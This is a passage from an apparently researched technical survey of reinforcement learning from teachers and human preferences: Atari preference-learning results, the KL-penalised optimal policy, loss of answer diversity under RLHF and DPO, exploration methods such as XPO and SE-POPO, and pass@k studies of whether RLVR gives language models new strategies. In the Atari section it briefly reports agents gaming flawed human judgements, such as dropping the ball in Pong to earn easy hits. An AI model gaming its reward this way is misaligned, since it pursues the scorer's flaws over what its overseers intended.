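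They found that combining the two sources could overcome faults in either. They suggest that the two probably go wrong in different situations, so each can make up for the other. This is plausible when a designer writes the reward and someone else corrects the driving, but less so when both sources reflect the same misunderstanding of the task, as they would if both came from a teacher who had never heard of the shortcut.

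### Comparing schedules at equal cost

A teacher can help at the start only, fade out gradually, step in after failure or stay throughout, as AlphaStar's human data did. Each schedule has at least one favourable result, but these studies do not establish which is best.

The comparison is harder because the methods use different amounts of computation and experience. Khan and colleagues' learning curves include the steps the agent takes with PPO but not the episodes its teacher played beforehand. MENTOR runs a second, stronger model alongside the student. Experiments on progressive point matching compare methods after the same number of training tokens, but its judge reads every attempt, in some versions several times. A binary search over 16 possible hint lengths takes about four extra groups of attempts for each failed task.

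Extra attempts can produce gains without any guidance. Suppose the student has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. A group of eight attempts includes a success 8% of the time, while five such groups include one 33% of the time. A method that uses five groups should therefore be compared with a baseline that can also use five. If the chance is one in 10,000, 40 attempts produce a success only 0.4% of the time, so a gain must come from the hint. Published averages mix both kinds of problem.

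The length of training matters too. An agent with a head start from human advice nearly always does better in a short training run, and an agent without one may need tens of millions of steps to catch up, as in the Atari games. An experiment that stops early cannot show whether advice improves final performance or only speeds up early learning.

A fair test would give copies of one model the same problems, reward and set of teacher solutions, and vary only the schedule of help, with one group getting none. Every group would have the same total computing budget, including whatever the teacher and any judge use, and would train until it stopped improving. Human time can't be converted into computing, so it would need to be reported separately. Torne and colleagues found that asking people more often saved robot time but used more answers, so the better choice depends on whether robot time or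 human answers are scarce.

As in the experiment proposed in the previous section, some problems should have a better solution that the teacher does not know. Average scores alone would not show whether a schedule had raised the best result students could reach or only helped more of them reach the existing best.

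## What preference feedback leaves free

Most of the agents in the previous section surpassed their teachers because their reward did not depend on a teacher's opinion. In RLHF, the reward comes from people's opinions. But people can judge behaviour they could never produce, so an agent trained on their judgements might still outperform anything they could demonstrate.

### A backflip without a demonstration

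Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips without demonstrations, which would have been hard to give because people can't easily operate a body so unlike their own. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the clip closer to the intended behaviour. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the robot trained on its predictions while the person kept comparing new clips. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could flip, land upright and flip again. Another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons.

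People only ranked the robot's movements, and the robot learned how to drive its joints through reinforcement learning. This probably worked because people can recognise partial progress towards a backflip. A robot that tips backwards slightly further than before looks closer to a flip, so a person can reward the improvement long before the first complete flip. The comparisons then work like the rewards for intermediate steps in Minecraft.

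The backflip was new to the robot, but Christiano and colleagues, who made these comparisons themselves, knew what one looks like. They assessed the result by watching it, since no score for backflips existed. The experiment shows that people can train behaviour they cannot demonstrate, but not that they would recognise a good strategy they had never imagined.

Judges also need to see new behaviour as it appears. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. The reward model had learned only from early clips, which showed only part of what mattered later.

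### Demonstrations and preferences in Atari games

A person can reward a near miss only if the agent produces one. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when near misses are rare. They used nine games, including Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where exploration is especially hard. An expert game tester recorded three to nine playthroughs of each game. Some agents imitated these recordings before learning from comparisons of short clips, while others learned only from the comparisons. The agents never saw the game's score.

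In most runs, a program compared clips using the real score, making as many as 6,800 comparisons, which removed human error from the test. The table gives average scores with the full number of comparisons. The agents in its last column also received automatic comparisons that ranked the tester's clips above their own early clips.

| Game | Demonstrator | Preferences only | Demonstrations and preferences |
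|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Hero | 71,023 | Not listed | 35,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |

Demonstrations helped greatly in the first four games. In Hero, extra comparisons did not help an agent that had no demonstrations. In Q\*bert, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without. Demonstrations made no significant difference in Beamrider, Breakout and Pong, and their effect in Seaquest was unclear. In Enduro, a racing game, they made the agent worse.

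Ibarz and colleagues report that agents surpassed the demonstrator in two games, Pong and Enduro. In the table, agents also scored higher than the demonstrator in Breakout, although results there varied widely between runs. The demonstrator was weak in Pong, losing by eight points on average, and Ibarz and colleagues describe the Enduro demonstrations as relatively poor. In the other six games, the agents fell well short of the demonstrator.

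The comparisons only partly explain those failures. When the researchers trained the same algorithm on the real score, it beat the demonstrator's average in four games, the same three as before plus Hero. In the remaining five, it did not beat that average even with a perfect reward at every step.

In Breakout, an example can steer an agent away from a better strategy. A player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and can score quickly by opening a gap and sending the ball behind the wall. The demonstrator never did this, and an agent's score depended heavily on whether it discovered this strategy. The automatic comparisons in favour of the demonstrator's clips lowered scores.

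Ibarz and colleagues also tried phasing out the penalty that kept agents close to the demonstrations. Scores rose in Enduro, where the demonstrations were poor, but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. A schedule that helps agents move past poor demonstrations can therefore also make them stop following good ones too early.

Human judges did better than the program only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. They tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this often trapped it in repetitive behaviour. In Pong and Breakout they rewarded hitting the ball more than scoring, so an agent could gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the score does not, and the agent became passive. Random errors in 5 to 10% of labels also contributed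 to the poor result in that game.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Developers keep language models close to a reference model partly for safety, but the KL penalty also affects how often a model gives novel answers. The solution of the training objective shows by how much. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

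Define a new policy by multiplying each answer's reference probability by e raised to its reward divided by β, then dividing by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

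$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best policy.

Suppose there are only two possible answers. The reference model gives a familiar one 99.9% of the time and a novel one 0.1% of the time, and the novel answer's reward is higher by 1, so people would prefer it 73% of the time. The odds of the novel answer under the best policy are

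$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{novel})}{\pi^*(\text{familiar})} = \frac{0.001}{0.999}\; e^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 0.5, the exponential is 7.4 and the novel answer's probability rises only to about 0.7%. At β = 0.1, the exponential is 22,026 and the probability rises to about 96%. The two answers are equally likely near β = 0.145.

Lowering the answer's reference probability a thousandfold, to one in a million, only halves the β at which it becomes as likely as the familiar one, to about 0.072. Unlike a quantilizer, the KL penalty sets no cap on how far an answer's probability can rise. The best policy rules out an answer completely only if the reference model does. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this for the case where the reference model gives every answer some probability.

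The penalty can still block novelty when the reference policy is overconfident, meaning that its actions vary very little. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this in control tasks by fixing a reference policy's average action at a level that earned 60% of the best possible performance and varying only how widely its actions spread around that average. As the spread approached zero, the penalty and its gradients exploded, and training became unstable or stopped improving, even though the policy's average action had not changed.

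### What sampling finds

The formula describes the best policy, but training has to reach it by sampling answers and rewarding them. At β = 0.05, the best policy would give the one-in-a-million answer about 99.8% of the time. If the model draws 100,000 answers from the reference policy, the chance that the novel one appears even once is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

In the other 90% of cases, nobody sees the answer, so training never rewards it. Lowering β further would change the best policy but not this first batch of samples.

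The calculation assumes that the model's chance of giving the answer stays fixed until the answer appears, but training on related answers can raise that chance. Hopper would almost never have performed a complete backflip at the start, but rewards for partial flips made a complete one more likely. Training may not make an unfamiliar proof more likely in this way if every partial version looks like a mistake to the judges.

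### How preference training loses variety

A model that starts with varied answers is more likely to find a novel one, but preference training tends to reduce that variety. Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that models trained by RLHF gave less diverse answers than models given only supervised fine-tuning, though RLHF also helped models handle new kinds of input. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites this loss of diversity and proposes a curiosity-based remedy.

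Later work narrowed down when variety is lost. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reduced it. DPO trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. After DPO, the models gave essentially the same answer each time they were asked 40 to 79% of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA. Some of this agreement is desirable because the questions are factual, so the figure doesn't measure how many good answers the models lost.

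Fine-tuning does not always preserve variety, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's outputs can be more or less varied than its training examples, depending on the model and the data, and that fine-tuning can correct both problems.

#### Raters who prefer the familiar

The same paper describes one cause, which Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025. When two answers are equally correct, annotators tend to prefer the one to which a pretrained base model assigns a higher probability. Collecting more comparisons does not solve this, because a reward model that predicts the annotators' choices perfectly also learns their bias.

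The formula for the best policy shows how much this could matter. Suppose raters lower an answer's score by α for every factor of e in its rarity. The novel answer is 999 times rarer than the familiar one, and the natural logarithm of 999 is 6.9, so with α = 0.1 its score advantage falls from 1 to 0.31. At β = 0.1, its probability under the best policy then falls from 96% to about 2%. If α is above 0.145, raters prefer the familiar answer, and the novel one remains less likely however small β is.

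This preference may be partly sensible. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that good human writing is not always predictable, but text that a model generates by choosing improbable words is often defective. A rater who distrusts strange answers will therefore usually be right, but the distrust does harm in the rare cases where the strange answer is better.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* followed models through their training and found that post-training made their writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing when they acted as judges. Developers often use language models as judges, and this result is some evidence against the worry that a model that writes in a narrower range of ways will also prefer a narrower range of writing.

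Reward models can also add biases that people do not share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested this by varying superficial features of answers, such as flattery and vagueness. These features correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained reward models, but at −0.12 with those of people. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of the comparisons. The test concentrated on known biases, so this rate does not estimate how often reward models are wrong in general. But the results show that a reward model may reject an answer that people would have liked.

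#### Training that concentrates on a few answers

Even unbiased scores can lead to a loss of variety. If two answers have the same reward, the best policy keeps them in the same proportion as the reference model did. But learned scores are rarely equal, and a weak penalty (a small β) magnifies small differences. A gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better-scoring answer over the other by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by 22,026 at β = 0.01. A small β can therefore make a rare but clearly better answer common, at the risk of nearly eliminating answers that score only trivially lower.

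Training can also favour common answers over equally good rare ones. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% and a wrong answer 60%. Correct answers earn 1 and the wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.4. In a simple version of REINFORCE, the average push on each answer is its probability multiplied by its reward minus the average reward. The common correct answer gets a push of 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18, and the rare one gets 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06. Both become more likely, but the gap between them grows.

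*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this concentration comes from maximising expected reward, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. It proposes dividing each answer's reward by the answer's probability. In the example, the pushes become 0.4 for the common answer and 0.8 for the rare one, and they balance when each has a probability of 50%. This protects variety that the model still has, but it cannot reward an answer that has never appeared. A very rare answer would also receive an enormous reward when it appeared, which could make training unstable.

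*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) similarly argues that as the penalty weight β shrinks, the reward term dominates each update, so training increasingly favors answers that already score well, even if the best policy would keep several. When β is zero, the objective has no term that preserves variety.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the direction of the KL divergence as the source of the problem, in a setting where answers are either right or wrong. An ideal target would give wrong answers no probability and keep the correct ones in the reference model's proportions. The usual form of the divergence is infinite if the trained model gives any probability to a wrong answer, so training cannot use this target directly. Swapping the two distributions makes the divergence finite, but large if the trained model gives too little probability to some of the correct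 answers. The paper cites experiments in which this change, or a compromise between the two directions, improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

When a model's answers become less varied, later reinforcement learning can also stall, as it can after too much fine-tuning. *PRISM* (2026) describes a control that makes the model sample different kinds of solution, and reports that this preserved diversity during reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming.

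### Exploring on purpose

Some remedies recover answers the model can already produce. Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, which prompts the model for several answers and an estimated probability for each. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) also describes DivPO, which selects rare, high-quality answers for preference training.

A prompt that asks for several answers may not need to ask for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized-sampling prompt, which asks for probabilities, with a plain request for many answers to simple questions. After 100 answers, Llama 8B had covered 92.4% of the possible answers with the plain request and 89.3% with verbalized sampling. For GPT-4o, the figures were 92.8% and 77.6%. The models could already produce the answers to these questions, so the test does not show whether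 either prompt would uncover a new strategy.

In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) instead changed what the model tries during training. Their method, XPO, builds on DPO. DPO rearranges the formula for π\* to express the difference between two rewards in terms of the model's own probabilities, and uses this to train the model directly on comparisons. In online DPO, the model keeps generating new pairs of answers for people or another model to compare. Xie and colleagues call this *passive exploration*, because the model tries only the answers that its current probabilities happen to produce.

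XPO repeats four steps:

1. Draw one answer from the current model and another, ỹ, from the reference model.
2. Ask a judge which is better.
3. Add the pair to all the earlier comparisons.
4. Choose the policy that minimises

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i) \;-\; \sum_i \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_i^{+})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^{+})} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_i^{-})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^{-})}\right)$$

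Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the other one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss, which fits the model to the comparisons. The first sum is new, and α now sets the strength of exploration. Minimising the first sum lowers the probability of answers the reference model tends to give.

In the example with two answers, only about one in 500 of online DPO's pairs at first includes the novel answer. The rest compare the familiar answer with itself, so the model learns nothing from them. XPO's first pairs are just as uninformative, but its extra term makes the familiar answer less likely, and no comparison yet counteracts that change. The model soon produces the novel answer. If the judge prefers it, the DPO loss keeps it likely; otherwise, further comparisons push the model back toward the familiar answer. XPO deliberately overestimates answers that have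 had little feedback, so that it either finds a better answer or corrects the overestimate.

#### What is proved

Xie and colleagues prove that passive exploration can fail even with just two answers. For a small enough β, some reference model exists for which online DPO has a substantial chance of staying clearly below the best policy for

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. At β = 0.01, this is about 134,000 rounds, and at β = 0.005 it is about 36 billion. The result concerns a worst case and does not predict how ordinary training will go.

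XPO provably needs a number of comparisons roughly proportional to C/ε² to come within ε of the best policy, with no exponential dependence on 1/β. C measures how many substantially different behaviours the candidate policies include. If any of a million unrelated answers could be the best, C is a million. XPO therefore isn't limited to the answers the reference model usually gives, but it would still have to search through those million possibilities.

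The proof for XPO assumes that some candidate policy matches the best one and that each round finds the exact minimum, which may be difficult for a large network. It also assumes that judges choose according to fixed underlying scores. If judges undervalue unfamiliar answers, the scores include that bias, and XPO gets better at finding answers the judges like.

The bound also grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out to solve this problem in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. XPO compares new answers with those of a fixed reference model. Suppose two new answers are 5 and 6 points better than the reference answer. People would prefer the first to the reference 99.3% of the time and the second 99.8% of the time, so it takes many comparisons to tell the two apart. If people compared the new answers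 with each other, they would choose the better one 73% of the time.

Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore periodically replaces the comparison model with the latest trained version, much as self-play gives an agent a stronger opponent. It also bases the exploration bonus on how often an answer would win instead of on its estimated reward. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons then grows with the seventh power of the reward range instead of exponentially. That growth is still steep, so the result is more useful as a proof that exponential growth is avoidable than as an estimate of how many comparisons real training would need.

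#### What the tests measured

Both teams trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models for three rounds. The table gives their results as percentages, and each row compares models from the same study.

| Test | Online DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues: AlpacaEval 2 | 27.3 | 29.4 | – |
| Xie and colleagues: Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 27.2 | – |
| Chen and colleagues: wins on held-out prompts | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
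| Chen and colleagues: AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

The gains are all in the same direction, but they are small. XPO leads by 2.0 and 2.3 points in the first two rows, but Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a training run with a different random seed can change win rates by three or four points. On the held-out prompts, which resemble the training prompts most closely, SE-POPO beat online DPO by less than one point.

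Chen and colleagues also tested a simplified version of SE-POPO, because the full version needs new samples during each update and ran too slowly. Models trained with XPO or the simplified SE-POPO wrote answers about 4% longer than models trained with DPO did. This is a predictable side effect of the bonus, which rewards models for moving away from earlier answers, and they can do that by writing longer ones.

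Language models made the training comparisons in both the XPO and SE-POPO studies, so the results provide little evidence about human raters. The tests measured the quality of chat answers, and neither team checked whether the models had found good answers that the reference model almost never gave. Both methods have strong proofs about exploration, but the experiments mainly show somewhat more efficient preference training.

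### Finding which limit applies

The Atari experiments show each kind of limit. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents without demonstrations made no progress even with accurate comparisons, because they rarely produced any behavior worth preferring. In Enduro, the constraint keeping agents close to the demonstrations played a similar role to the KL penalty, and scores rose when the researchers relaxed it. In Pong, agents did worse with human judges than with a program that had access to the score.

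Researchers could look for the same limits in a language model by using tasks where they know a better answer that the reference model almost never gives. They would need an independent measure of quality, such as how a dish tastes when cooked from a written recipe. Some raters would compare the better answer with a familiar one before learning the results, and others would do so afterwards. If the first group rejected the better answer and the second group preferred it, the limit would be the raters' foresight. If both groups preferred it but the reward model scored it lower, the limit would be the reward model.

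Once the reward model favoured the better answer, the researchers could measure the gap in reward and the answer's probability under the reference model, then calculate the best policy for the β they used. If the answer was unlikely under that policy, the penalty was keeping it rare. If it was likely but the trained model still never gave it, the answer had probably not been sampled during training. To confirm this, they could insert the answer into a few early batches and then stop. If the model kept giving the answer, the problem had been a lack of samples.

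Lowering β alone would not isolate the effect of the penalty, because it can also narrow what the model samples. The researchers would therefore need to train at several values of β, each with and without the inserted answer. If lowering β helped only the models trained with the answer, then both the penalty and the sampling had limited improvement.

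## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new strategies

When a model starts giving good answers that it almost never gave before, training may have produced a new strategy or only made an existing one more frequent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made large gains in mathematics without demonstrations of how to reason, but its base model had already been trained on a great deal of human mathematics. Since 2025, researchers have argued over which explanation fits training with verifiable rewards, partly because they disagree about what counts as "new".

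### Three meanings of "new"

A strategy may be new only in the sense that the model rarely used it before training. For example, a model might try proof by induction on a certain kind of problem once in 50 attempts before training and almost every time afterward. This change is useful, but the model didn't discover the strategy during training.

A strategy may instead have been out of reach, meaning that it would not have appeared in any number of attempts researchers could practically make. A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so no strategy is strictly impossible, and whether one is out of reach depends on the number of attempts. A strategy with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each attempt has a 0.1% chance of appearing at least once in 1,024 attempts and a 63% chance in a million.

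A strategy can also be new to people, meaning that nobody has found it before. A model that learns induction after never producing it in a million attempts has gained a lot, but mathematicians have used induction for centuries. Conversely, before any reinforcement learning, a model's first attempt might be a proof that no person has written.

None of these directly tests whether the strategy was absent from the training text. A model may never use a method described there, and it may combine two methods that no text combines. Few developers publish their training text, so most experiments test only whether the starting model could already use a strategy.

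### Counting attempts

Researchers usually measure reach by pass@k with a large k. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A benchmark score is an average over many problems, and which of two models scores higher can change as k grows. Here is an example with two problems, A and B.

| Model | Success per attempt (A, B) | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
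|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30%, 1% | 15.5% | 40.0% | 57.3% | 96.2% |
| After training | 90%, 0% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The trained model is much better for anyone who needs a single answer, but it never solves B. The starting model has a 92% chance of solving B at least once in 256 attempts. With eight or more attempts, the starting model has the higher average.

A reversal like this shows that training has left the model unable to solve some problems it could solve before. The model may still have learned to solve others, because its average score would also fall if it lost two problems and gained one.

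### Starting models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues found the same reversal in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on six sets of mathematics problems. They also ran comparisons in programming and in mathematics with images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

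Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the starting models. On AIME 2024, the starting model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The researchers also took 16 answers from each model to each of two AIME problems and measured how likely the starting model was to write each answer. The trained model's answers resembled those the starting model was most likely to write.

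The sample was only two problems, and perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer. If the starting model gives each token of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 80%, the perplexity is 1.25. If one decisive token has a probability of one in a million instead, the perplexity rises only to 1.27. An answer could therefore have an ordinary perplexity even if it depends on a step that the starting model would almost never take.

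The reversal is robust. Yue and colleagues got similar results with six reinforcement learning algorithms. Drawing 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly. Sampling the trained model more randomly also helped, but the starting model still overtook it. Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that the losses occur because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can settle on a common wrong approach to a problem before the model produces a correct attempt. It predicts that the losses fall mainly on problems that the starting model solves only occasionally. With a success rate of 1%, a group of 16 attempts contains no success 85% of the time.

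### Right answers for wrong reasons

Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model guessing at random has a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts, so pass@1024 can count a problem as solved when the model cannot solve it.

Yue and colleagues partly ruled out lucky guesses by reading the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the starting model had written at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the starting model had done so for 5 of 6 problems, excluding one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. In programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and a guess would almost never do so, the starting models also caught up with the trained ones.

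Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, went further and counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. They used a smaller language model to grade each solution several times and checked some of its grades on the hardest problems by hand.

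The starting model caught up with the trained model under ordinary pass@k, as in the earlier study. But the trained model stayed ahead under the stricter count on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. AIME 2025 is the better evidence because its problems appeared after the starting model's training data ended. The difference was small on two easier sets of problems, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

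The judge was trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it may overrate reasoning in the style that reinforcement learning produces, and a few checks by hand might not reveal this. The two studies also differ on how often the starting model's rare successes are guesses. One had people read solutions to a handful of problems, while the other used an imperfect judge to assess many solutions from a single pair of models.

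Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO makes sound reasoning more common, provided that sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose 20% of attempts reason soundly and 90% of those reach the right answer, compared with 10% of the rest. The average reward is 0.26, and its standard deviation is 0.44. The average advantage is then

$$\frac{0.9-0.26}{0.44} \approx 1.5 \quad\text{for sound reasoning,}\qquad \frac{0.1-0.26}{0.44} \approx -0.4 \quad\text{for unsound.}$$

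Training therefore favours sound reasoning, even though the reward depends only on the answer. But the proof concerns reasoning that the model already produces 20% of the time. It shows that training makes a good strategy more common, which Yue and colleagues do not dispute.

Programming problems are harder to solve by guessing. Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, a 2025 model that outperformed its starting model at up to 1,024 attempts and kept its lead on a set of recent programming problems. So the reversal doesn't happen in every case, even when lucky guesses are unlikely.

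### Whether longer training helps

NVIDIA's ProRL (2025) suggests that earlier experiments trained models too briefly and on too narrow a range of tasks. ProRL starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Its developers combined GRPO with other measures, such as periodically replacing the reference model, to keep the model exploring during a long run. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed even when sampled many times.

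In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of ProRL and six other trained models. Four of the eight researchers had also worked on ProRL. The team sorted the questions by which model answered them correctly at least once, typically in 4,096 or 8,192 attempts for mathematics and 1,024 or more for other subjects.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
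|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses outnumbered gains in all eight comparisons. Chance affects individual questions, since a question that both models solve once in 8,192 attempts has a 23% probability of counting as gained and the same probability of counting as lost. But on average this noise adds equally to gains and losses, so it can't explain why ProRL lost more than three times as many questions as it gained.

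Most of the improvement came on questions the starting model could already solve. On a graph-colouring task, ProRL was right on its first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every question when given 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL kept a lead up to the largest number of attempts tested, so part of its original claim still holds.

Some of the questions that the starting model solved and ProRL did not may be ones that the starting model only guessed correctly. Many of the benchmarks check only the final answer, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, so a model given thousands of attempts can get credit for a lucky guess. Their results also show that ProRL's final answers varied much less than the starting model's, which gave it fewer chances to guess correctly.

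Longer training did not reliably help in their own runs. They trained another model of the same size with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and tested it during training. On a set of olympiad problems, it had gained 13 questions and lost 22 after 30 steps, and gained 5 and lost 61 after 300. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, it was ahead of the starting model partway through training, then fell behind.

Later work explains how an average can hide real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some with no success in 256 attempts became solvable after training, while a larger number that had been solvable no longer were. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had at first failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. If this holds up, much of the loss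 comes from continuing to train on problems that the model already solves. However, pass@256 counts any correct answer, so it does not exclude lucky guesses either.

Results may also differ for agents that act in several steps, for example by using tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) adds a second limit to pass@k, the depth of interaction T, and reports that training made a small set of problems solvable, with the advantage appearing at 64 attempts. An agent that interacts with its surroundings can collect information that was not in its training text, so such a gain need not come from better reasoning alone. The measure again counts success at the task, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

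Training a model on solutions from a stronger one is a more dependable way to widen the range of problems it can solve than reinforcement learning, though the stronger model already has any strategies it learns this way. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same data set, one by imitating the solutions in it and one by reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts per problem, the imitation-trained copy solved 66.9% of Minerva and the reinforcement-trained copy solved 55.2%, compared with 63.2% before training. With a single attempt, the reinforcement-trained copy did better, solving 40.8% compared with 36.0%.

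### Rewarding unfamiliar attempts

If ordinary reinforcement learning repeats what already works, developers can reward a model for trying something else. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, did this with a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of their group. The model's internal activity while it processes answer i provides a list of numbers, h_i. The reward becomes

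$$r_i + b\; h_i^{\top}\Big(\lambda I + \sum_{j} h_j h_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1} h_i$$

where r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, b sets the size of the bonus, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The sum runs over the whole group. If seven of eight answers point in the same direction and the eighth in a perpendicular one, each with length 1, then with λ = 0.1 the bonus is 0.14b for each of the seven and 0.91b for the odd one out.

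This approach compares meaning better than counting different words, because two wordings of the same proof should produce similar activity. But it depends on what the model has already learned to distinguish. Using the same measure to pick varied answers from a large pool helped stronger models but made some weaker ones do worse.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the bonus and compared it with ordinary GRPO on three sets of mathematics problems. With many attempts per problem (large k), the GRPO model did worse than the starting model, while the model trained with the bonus did as well or better. On AIME 2024, 80 attempts with the bonus did as well as 256 without it. The starting model also gave lower probability to the bonus-trained model's answers than to its own, and higher probability to the GRPO model's answers.

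The comparison of probabilities included wrong answers as well as right ones, so an improbable answer may be inventive or simply bad. The tests also scored only final answers, so they did not exclude lucky guesses. This matters more here than in most of the other studies because a model that varies its answers makes more distinct guesses. Tuyls and colleagues show that a model can become more accurate without narrowing the range of problems it can solve. It is still unknown whether the additional successes involve new reasoning.

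### Building a strategy from parts

Sampling from the starting model can underestimate what training could reach, because the model changes as it trains. Suppose a strategy has two parts, and the model uses each independently in 1% of its attempts, so it uses both in one attempt out of 10,000. If some problems need only one part, training on those problems can make each part common. Once the model uses each part in half of its attempts, it uses both in one attempt out of four. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training on solvable sub-tasks can build complex lines of reasoning that the starting model lacked.

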